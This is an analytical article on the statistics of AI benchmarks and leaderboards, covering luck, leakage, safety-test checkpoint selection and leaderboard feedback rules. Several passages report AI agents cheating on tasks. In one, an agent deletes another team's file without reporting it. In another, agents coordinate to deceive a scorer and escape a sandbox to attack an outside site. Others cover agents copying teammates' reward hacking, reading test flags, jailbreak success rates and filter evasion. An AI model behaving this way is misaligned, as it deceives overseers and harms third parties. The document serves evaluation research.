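Agent benchmarks offer more evidence on scores than on ranks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) and *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collect new problems from code repositories, partly because developers often build and tune their agents on SWE-bench. Leading agents scored poorly on the new problems in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, but low scores alone don't show whether the new problems were harder or the old scores were inflated.

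*MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well agents use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models scored higher on the public half, with gaps from −0.8 to +9.6 points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open models. Since nearly all the models share the gap, the public tasks are probably easier. The differences between developers could indicate leakage or tuning, but the evidence is inconclusive. For two models that score near 50% and have an error correlation of 0.5, luck typically moves the difference between their gaps by about 3.2 points. The largest difference between the developers' averages is 4.6 points, about 1.5 times that. Averages over several models are less noisy than single models' gaps, but the comparison covers few models. *MCP-Atlas* sensibly treats the gaps as a reason for further checks,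 not as proof of leakage.

Some drops on fresh tasks are too large to be luck. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 405B averaged 40% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 1% on those from 2025. The reasoning models in the study fell by 7% to 30%. The comparison doesn't separate leakage from difficulty. But harder problems should have affected every model to some extent, so Llama's drop to 1% needs a further explanation. NitiBench+ cites a finding that several model families did up to 13% worse on GSM1k, a private replica of a public arithmetic test, than on the original.

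### When an old lead expires

A real lead on old tasks can disappear on new ones because the work has changed. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined 28 models' results on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems released between May 2023 and April 2025. After they merged related models, a model's score in one month differed from its score the next month by 8.2 points on average. Scores 12 months apart differed by 18.7 points.

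With about 44 problems a month, luck alone would produce an average error of about eight points for a model scoring near 50%. That is enough to explain the error after one month, but not the much larger error after a year. Leakage is probably not the main cause, because recent scores still predicted clearly better than older ones when Thomas and colleagues used only problems newer than each model's training data.

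Much of this error affects all models alike and leaves their order unchanged, but the rest can change it. Thomas and colleagues also tested 19 open models on 12 datasets that covered many years. In one, models sorted about two million research papers by subject from their titles, which is enough data to make luck negligible. Picking the model with the best average over all earlier years led to Llama-3.1-70B in each of 11 target years, but Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode was the best model in ten of them. This was the worst failure in the study. Across all the datasets, using the latest year's scores instead of the long-run average roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best model.

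First place can change even faster when models have similar scores. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark of 12 forecasting models that receives new data every week, first place moved among four models over four weeks. Without error bars on the weekly leads, these changes could be due to luck, a change in the data or both.

A buyer should therefore confirm a lead on tasks that are as recent as possible and close to its own work. But there may be too few recent tasks to rely on alone. When Thomas and colleagues chose models month by month, using only the latest month led to worse choices than averaging all earlier months, even though it predicted scores more accurately. A forecasting model that used the whole history did better than either.

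## Choosing a model by its safety results

Many safety tests count failures, such as cheating on a task or helping with a harmful request, so the model with the lowest score wins. Luck then makes the winner look safer than it is. Developers face this problem even with a single model, because they save many versions, called checkpoints, during training and can release any of them.

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints on 300 episodes each, where an episode is one attempt at one task. Every checkpoint has a true failure rate of 2%, so each should fail six times on average. If F(k) is the chance that a checkpoint fails at most k times and luck is independent, the average number of failures for the best checkpoint is:

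(1 − F(0))²⁰ + (1 − F(1))²⁰ + (1 − F(2))²⁰ + … = 0.95 + 0.72 + 0.29 + 0.04 + … = 2.0

The best checkpoint therefore shows a failure rate of about 0.7%, a third of the true rate. The worst shows about 11 failures, or 3.6%, so the best looks five times as safe as the worst, although all 20 are equally safe. If the checkpoints' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best will show about three failures instead of two.

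On a capability leaderboard, a two-point gain from luck turns 75% into 77%, which hardly changes a buyer's plans. In these safety results, luck makes the chosen checkpoint's measured failure rate a third of its true rate. A company that gives it a million similar tasks would expect about 6,700 failures and get 20,000.

| Episodes per checkpoint | Average failures per checkpoint | Rate shown by the best of 20 (true rate 2%) |
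|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 60 | 1.5% |

The chosen checkpoint needs a fresh test to estimate its true failure rate. Another 300 episodes would give only a rough estimate, since a checkpoint with a true rate of 2% could easily fail from 2 to 11 times. Measuring the rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 episodes, but only the chosen checkpoint needs to be run on them.

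Another option is to judge the chosen checkpoint on a different measure. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) ranked checkpoints by how sycophantically they answered 203 prompts, then compared the chosen ones on how often they refused harmful requests. Luck in the ranking should distort the refusal results much less than the sycophancy scores.

Choosing on the test data sometimes does little harm. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) measured the effect for a classifier that detects harmful text, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Choosing the checkpoint on the test data instead of on held-out data raised F1 by 0.019 on one of six test sets and by less than 0.01 on the other five. But F1 on a test with many harmful examples is less sensitive to luck than a count of two or three rare failures.

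### What zero failures can show

A model with no failures in n episodes may still have a true failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. If a developer tests only one checkpoint and sees no failures in 300 episodes, the true failure rate is probably below 1%.

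With K checkpoints, there are K chances of a clean record. Replacing 5% with 5%/K, as in a Bonferroni correction, gives a bound that holds for whichever one the developer chooses:

upper bound ≈ ln(20 × K)/n

| Checkpoints tested | Upper bound after zero failures | With 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0/n | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.6/n | 1.5% |
| 20 | 6.0/n | 2.0% |
| 100 | 7.6/n | 2.5% |

Choosing from 20 checkpoints doubles the bound, so the developer needs twice as many episodes to make the same claim. The bound also rises when the chosen checkpoint has a few failures. With two failures in 300 episodes, the bound is 2.1% for a single checkpoint and 3.3% for the best of 20.

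These bounds hold only for independent episodes. If the 300 episodes are 60 scenarios run five times each, and a model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the bound for one checkpoint with a clean record is about 5%, not 1%.

### How much safety results vary between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. An AI judge classed each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got different verdicts under different settings. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the verdict from many answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 but 90.3% at temperature 1.

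Totals vary less than these figures suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. At 90.3% agreement, about 85 of the 876 verdicts would differ. If each change were equally likely to make the model look safer or less safe, the changes would typically shift the total by about nine requests, or one percentage point. That hardly matters for a model that refuses 80% of requests, but it could reverse the order of two models that fail 1% and 2% of the time.

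The noise also depends on which requests a test includes. Larsen found that 89% of the requests for copyrighted text had unstable verdicts, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test with many borderline requests therefore needs more runs.

Results vary even at a temperature of zero. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12–58% of answers were identical when the test was repeated, and 1.0–4.3% of verdicts changed. Most of these changes canceled each other out, but one of the paper's safety measures still differed by 0.01 to 0.06 between runs.

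*SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests AI agents against a set of attacks, ran 60 cases three times. The overall success rate of the attacks stayed fairly stable, but only 16 of the 30 risk categories had the same number of successful attacks each time. With an average of two cases per category, the benchmark can't reliably show which model is safest in a given category.

Noise can also differ between candidates. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran one safety benchmark five times each on a model and one fine-tuned version of it, and found that the results generally varied more after fine-tuning. When candidates are equally safe, the one with the noisiest score has the best chance of ranking first by luck.

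### Which gaps on the Gray Swan tracker are real?

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

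| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, which implies at least 125 runs per model. Some scenarios probably had more than five runs, because GPT-6.2 Sol's score of 1.1% is not a whole number of runs out of 125. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, close to the 1.8 points that 125 independent runs would give.

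The table below shows the gaps between models divided by their standard errors, under two assumptions. The first is that all 125 runs are independent. The second is that a model always does the same thing in a given scenario, which leaves only 25 independent observations.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard errors, independent runs | Standard errors, identical runs within scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
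| Astra and Fable 5.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 | 42.9 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Only the gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 is clearly too large to be luck. Under either assumption, it would pass a Bonferroni correction for all 190 pairs of models, which requires about 3.7 standard errors. Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Neon is probably real if the runs are mostly independent, but the other three gaps could be luck. A paired comparison, scenario by scenario, might show that some of those three are real.

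Luck could also explain the order at the top. The six best-known scores from OpenAI and Anthropic at the top of the ranking run from 0.8% to 4.1%. If six models all had a true cheating rate of 2.5% and 125 independent runs each, the lowest score would average 0.9% and the highest 4.4%, so the benchmark can't show that the six differ. If Astra's 0.8% means it cheated in one of 125 runs, the upper bound on its true rate is 3.7%, or 6.4% after allowing for its selection from 20 models.

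A buyer can therefore use the tracker to avoid models that cheat in half their runs, but this evidence alone does not justify choosing Astra over Fable 5.2. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and publishes every result, which limits leakage and unreported attempts on its leaderboard. Developers may still have used similar tests of their own to choose which checkpoints to release.

### When the best attempt is the result that matters

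A cheating rate measures how often a model misbehaves, so a score that is low by luck is an error. Tests for dangerous abilities instead check whether a model can do something at all. If a model breaks into a computer network in one of 50 honest attempts, it has that ability, and dismissing the 2% success rate as luck would hide it.

People who misuse a model can also try repeatedly and keep the attempt that worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent:

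chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt to break a model's safety rules has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 87%. In Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026, people tried to get models to break their safety rules. The most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, broke them in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

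*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use software tools, reports a similar measure called Fail@k, which counts a case as failed if at least one of k runs ends in an unsafe action. Fail@k can only rise or stay the same as k grows, so a rise from adding runs does not mean the model has become less safe. Comparisons are fair only if every model gets the same number of runs. Many vulnerable cases failed within the first few runs, while others took more.

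The same reasoning applies to prompts. An evaluator who tries ten prompts to get a model to perform a dangerous task should judge the model by the most successful one, rather than average them as SIREN does with tuned prompts, because an attacker would use the best one. But luck can inflate that prompt's measured success rate, so the evaluator needs to test it on new tasks to estimate how often it works. Multiple-choice tests are unsuitable for keeping the best of many attempts, because random guessing on a four-option question would find the right answer at least once in 20 attempts 99.7% of the time.

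Grading must also be strict. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, 63% of the tasks that a model cannot do will have at least one false success after 100 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated 50 harmful requests 100 times each. A grader that looked only for standard refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, because it also accepted incoherent answers. Informal manual reading found at least one success for about 42% of the requests.

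Attempts that succeed by cheating don't show the ability either. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks, in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions or read the flag from the test's own files. An evaluator should remove such passes before taking the best attempt.

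### Weighing missed hazards against false alarms

Most corrections for luck limit only false picks, such as funds without skill. The method that Harvey and Liu published in 2020 also estimates how many skilled funds a test misses, so that investors can set the bar according to what each mistake costs them. It works as follows:

1. Assume that some share of the funds, such as 10%, truly have skill.
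2. Redraw the months and rank the funds. Treat the top 10% as skilled, with the alphas they had in this draw, and set the alphas of all the others to zero.
3. Redraw the months of this adjusted data many times, and test the funds each time. Count the false picks and the missed funds, which is possible because step 2 fixed which funds have skill.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new rankings, because luck affects which funds reach the top 10%.
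5. Choose the bar that gives an acceptable ratio of missed funds to false picks. An investor who considers a false pick five times as costly might accept five missed funds for each one.

The assumed share is a matter of judgment, but the data can limit it. In one collection of trading strategies, about 22% had a t-statistic above 2. Some of those were lucky, so Harvey and Liu assumed the true share was lower.

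In a safety test, a discovery means finding a hazard, and missing one may do much more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a developer tests 100 checkpoints on 300 episodes each. Ninety have a true failure rate of 1%, which the developer considers acceptable, and ten have a rate of 3%, which is hazardous. The table shows what happens when the developer flags every checkpoint with at least a given number of failures. Harm is in units of one false alarm.

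| Failures needed for a flag | Acceptable checkpoints flagged | Hazardous checkpoints missed | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.7 | 0.2 | 32 | 36 |
| 5 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 17 | 27 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 9 | 30 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5 | 43 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4 | 65 |
| 11 | 0.02 | 7.1 | 7 | 142 |

An ordinary test at the 5% level would flag checkpoints with seven or more failures and miss two of the ten hazardous ones. A Bonferroni correction for 100 tests would require 11 failures and miss seven of the ten. These rules make sense for avoiding false claims, but here they let hazardous checkpoints pass. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is five failures.

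The result depends on the assumed number of hazardous checkpoints. If there were only five, the best bar would rise to six failures. A developer should try several plausible numbers and, if they lead to different bars, keep the lower one when false alarms do little harm. That is often the case, because the developer can retest a flagged checkpoint before discarding it.

### Faults that repeating the test cannot reveal

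All these calculations assume that the test can detect the fault. If a model misbehaves only in situations that the test leaves out, running thousands more episodes will shrink the error bar around its low measured failure rate without revealing the fault.

Testing agents only on their own, however many times, would miss cheating that they pick up from teammates. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

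Faisal reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. Agents in the same test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It also warns that some risks depend on a company's controls as well as the model, and that models may recognize when someone is testing them.

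Testing more candidates can even make it more likely that the chosen one has an undetected fault. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that write up to 256 answers to a prompt, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and keep the remaining answer with the highest quality score. As the number of answers grew, the systems more often chose one that had passed the filter but that a second safety classifier labeled unsafe. This happened mainly because unsafe answers that the filter had missed scored higher on quality than safe ones. Running the same filter again would not catch these unsafe answers. The experiment compared answers, not models, but a developer who picks the most capable of many checkpoints that pass a safety test runs a similar risk.

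A different way of checking for cheating can uncover more of it. Earlier audits of the hacking benchmark that Kouremetis used had found cheating in 0.3% of logs, or 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis examined each run individually and found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The difference is far larger than luck would produce, but the audits covered different models and settings, so the methods may not explain all of it.

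*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. It therefore plants loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This works only for the planted loopholes, but saved transcripts can help with the others. The US standards agency NIST notes that SWE-bench's public logs let outsiders measure the effect of a loophole that nobody had known about when the agents ran.

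## Leaderboard rules that limit the effect of luck

Readers can correct a score for luck only if they know how many variants competed and how each did on every task. A leaderboard's operator decides whether to publish that information, how many tasks to use, and how much feedback to give developers on each submission.

### The Ladder

A developer who sees an exact score after every submission can use those scores to fit the hidden tasks. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a contest of yes/no questions. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that scored at least 50%, and then submits their majority answer to each question. With 4,000 questions and 400 random submissions, the final public score would be about 57%, compared with about 52% for the best single random submission. The attacker would still score 50% on new questions.

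The Ladder is an algorithm that limits this feedback:

1. Set a margin, such as one point.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden tasks.
3. If it beats the developer's displayed best score by more than the margin, display the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, display the old best score again.

| Submission | Score on hidden tasks | Score it must beat | Score displayed |
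|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.8% | None | 72% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 73% | 72% |
| 3 | 73.4% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 73.9% | 74% | 73% |
| 5 | 70.2% | 74% | 73% |
| 6 | 75.2% | 74% | 75% |

The developer gets the same response to submissions 4 and 5, although their scores differ by 3.7 points. In the attack above, only six or seven of the 400 random submissions would set a new record even without a margin, so the attacker would have little to combine.

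Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score probably stays close to the highest true score submitted so far, however the developer uses the feedback. After k submissions on n tasks with margin η:

chance of an error above ε + η ≤ exp(1 + (1/η + 2) × ln(4k/η) − 2ε²n)

With the best choice of margin, the error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of k, the number of submissions, whereas with exact scores it can grow with √k. But the guarantee is very loose on small benchmarks. For 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, it limits the error to about 16 points with 10,000 tasks and 45 points with 500.

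The practical evidence for the Ladder therefore comes from tests. Blum and Hardt tried a version that sets the margin at one paired standard error. It kept the bias small under their attack, while the scores from Kaggle's usual method quickly became inaccurate. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo contest, where it changed the final top ten only by swapping sixth and eighth place. That contest had little overfitting to prevent, so this test shows only that the rule does little harm.

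The main drawback is that small improvements stay hidden until they add up to more than the margin. With a margin of 1.5 points, two real gains of 0.8 points would appear as a single gain. The Ladder also doesn't prevent the ordinary winner's curse, because a submission can clear the margin by luck. If the margin is one standard error, a submission no better than the last will clear it about 16% of the time.

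A developer with several accounts can get around the limit on feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tasks needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which makes extra accounts useless.

Publishing separate scores for several subjects also weakens the protection, because a submission can set a record in one subject without raising the average. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten subject scores each. Their attacker submitted thousands of systems that sent each prompt at random to one of two models, then combined these systems by majority vote. When the attacker saw only record averages, the final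 system came first on the reused tasks but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This share rose to 95% when the attacker also saw the subject scores of every system that no earlier system had matched or beaten in every subject.

The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, so they don't show how often ordinary development causes this problem. Allouah and Duchi propose a Frontier Ladder, which releases subject scores only when they clearly improve the best result under some weighting of the subjects. A simpler precaution is to update one overall score regularly and publish subject scores rarely.

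### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a similar safeguard for developers who need to check many results, not just the best one. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, uses a set of open tasks that the developer can study and a set of hidden ones:

1. Score the system on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, report the open score.
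3. Otherwise, report the hidden score with some noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold is three points. If a system scores 76% on the open tasks and 75% on the hidden ones, the reported score is 76%. If the developer then tunes it to 84% on the open tasks without improving the hidden score, the reported score is about 75% and the budget falls by one.

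The number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of hidden tasks, provided that few of the checks reveal overfitting. As with the Ladder, the exact guarantee is impractical. The published formula requires about 69 million hidden tasks for 1,000 answers accurate to within five points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence.

A low threshold also uses up the budget quickly. Dwork and colleagues give a threshold of one percentage point as an example, but with 500 tasks in each set, a model with a true success rate of 75% would get two scores that differ by more than that about 70% of the time through luck alone. The Ladder suits a public ranking better because it tracks only the best score and never has to stop. Thresholdout is more useful during development, when a team also wants to know whether a weaker version's score is real.

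### How large a benchmark should be

To reduce the inflation of the top score, the number of tasks must grow with the square of the precision wanted:

tasks needed = current tasks × (current inflation/target inflation)²

If luck inflates the top score by 0.9 points on 500 tasks, halving that inflation to 0.45 points takes 2,000 tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation at 1.12 points for first place alone on SWE-bench Verified. They calculate from this that reducing it to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and to a tenth of a point about 63,000.

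The rule assumes that the models, their error correlations and the kind of task stay the same, and that the best models are exactly equal. The inflation falls faster if the best models truly differ, because more tasks help to separate them, and more slowly if more closely matched models enter. A higher starting estimate of the inflation also raises the number of tasks needed. With the highest bootstrap estimate for SWE-bench Verified, 1.91 points, cutting the inflation to half a point would take about 7,300 tasks instead of 2,500.

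An operator who wants to rank models reliably may need still more tasks. With the task-by-task variance in the earlier example of models A and B, detecting a one-point gap 80% of the time takes about 9,400 tasks. The added tasks should be new and unrelated, not variants of existing ones.

Running all 173 SWE-bench entries on 1,500 more tasks would take 259,500 runs, while running only the 13 in the top tier would take 19,500. The operator could then rank those 13 on the new tasks alone.

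### Private tests and withdrawn scores

More tasks or votes reduce the effect of luck on each hidden try's score, but readers still don't know how many tries there were. After investigating private testing on Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current policy of the operator, now called Arena.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses | Arena's policy in 2026 |
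|---|---|---|
| Publish every score permanently, including those of private variants | Hidden tries | Developers can withdraw unreleased models and get the results privately |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Number of tries | No limit except the site's capacity |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Unequal access to Arena data | No such rule |
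| Favor battles that most reduce uncertainty about the ranking | Noisy ratings | Mostly equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all removed models | Unexplained removals | A public list of models retired from battles |

Arena has therefore fully adopted only the last one. It does bar developers from stopping a test of a model that is already public, and it publishes the score when the test ends.

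Arena first responded to the study, in a reply Willison quotes, by saying that it publishes only the released model's score, so developers can't simply report their highest test result. Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest. Arena also argued that private tests help developers find their best models, and that large companies test more because they build more. Those are good reasons to allow private tests, but not to hide how many took place.

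Publishing every score would let readers correct for all the variants a developer tested on the site, but it would also reveal unfinished products to competitors. Some developers might then do their testing elsewhere. A compromise would be to publish the number of variants when a model is released and their scores a few months later.

A limit of three variants would considerably reduce the effect of luck. After 3,000 votes each, the best of three identical variants gains about five rating points from luck, compared with 13 for the best of 27. But if the limit applies only to variants tested at the same time, nine successive rounds would still allow 27 tries. The limit should therefore cover all variants tested before a release.

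Arena relies mainly on fresh votes. It originally promised provisional scores only for developers that had tested more than ten variants at once. The current policy marks the score of every model tested anonymously before release as preliminary, but it requires only "enough fresh votes" instead of 2,000. The label warns readers but doesn't correct the score. Arena could correct it by dropping the old votes, which it is able to do. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, on July 12, 2026 Arena updated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to count only votes from July 1 onward. The changelog doesn't include a reason.

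On a benchmark with public tasks, the operator cannot enforce a limit on tries, because developers can run the tasks themselves. It can require a signed statement of the number of tries, but this depends on developers being honest. None of the public records that Yang and Chen audited included a complete log of candidates. Similar variants count as fewer tries, so developers should also submit the variants' task results, or at least the lowest correlation between their scores.

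### Releasing task-level results

When a leaderboard publishes every model's result on every task, outsiders can calculate paired standard errors and error correlations. Xu and colleagues applied RULER to 14 benchmarks without running any models, because SWE-bench, Tau2-Bench, AlpacaEval, WildBench and LiveBench had released such results.

On a hidden benchmark, these results could help developers tune to the test, as the attacks on subject scores show. The operator can avoid this by calculating the error bars and rank intervals itself and releasing the task results only when it retires the tasks. Until then, readers must trust its calculations.

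### Should tiers replace ranks?

Tiers discourage developers from advertising leads that the benchmark cannot support. But readers lose the order within each tier, which is still the best available guess if the scores are equally precise. The size of a tier also depends on the chosen rank intervals. On Tau2 Airline, the top tier contains five models with 80% intervals and all seven with 90% intervals. Two models on either side of a boundary may be as hard to separate as two in the same tier.

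Since November 2025, Arena (2025) has given every model a unique rank and a "rank spread", which shows how uncertain that rank is by giving the model's best and worst possible ranks. The best is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of the model's own.

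Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can be wrong. Suppose model A's interval is 1,510–1,530, B's is 1,480–1,500 and C's is 1,470–1,540. A is clearly above B, but their rank spreads, 1–2 and 2–3, overlap at second place.

Comparing separate confidence intervals is also inefficient when models take the same tasks. If two models have equal standard errors and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the lead reaches about five standard errors of the paired difference. Operators of such benchmarks should use paired differences instead.

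LLM Stats, a smaller leaderboard, publishes each model's estimated skill minus three standard deviations, which protects against lucky newcomers. If 20 equally good models had independent errors, the top rating would still average about 1.1 standard deviations below the true skill. But a model's rating can rise just because it has played more matches.

For most leaderboards, the best display is a sorted list of scores with a rank interval for each model and a mark beside every model that could be the best. The operator should announce a winner only when exactly one model has that mark.

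### Checklist for a claimed record

1. **What is the claim?** A high score, a lead over one rival and first place in a whole field need different evidence.
2. **How large is the lead compared with its noise?** Divide it by the paired standard error. If nobody has published that, use one model's own standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), as a rough substitute.
3. **Are the tasks related?** If many share a text, template or code repository, look for clustered standard errors.
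4. **How many tries were there?** Against a rival chosen in advance, a lead should exceed about 1.6 standard errors after one try, 2.3 after five, 2.6 after ten, 2.9 after 27 and 3.3 after 100. These figures assume independent tries. Similar variants need a smaller lead.
5. **Did both models have the same conditions?** Check the benchmark version, tools, computing resources, number of runs and judge. Each model should also have had a suitable prompt.
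6. **Can you use the version that was tested?** A customized model's score may not apply to the public release.
7. **Could the tasks have leaked, or did the developer tune to them?** Standard errors cover neither problem.
8. **Does the lead hold on fresh tasks?** The comparison should include some models from the middle of the board.
9. **What score should you plan around?** Use one corrected for the winner's curse, or the score on fresh tasks.
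10. **Which other models could be the best?** If several could, choose among them by price, speed and results on your own work.
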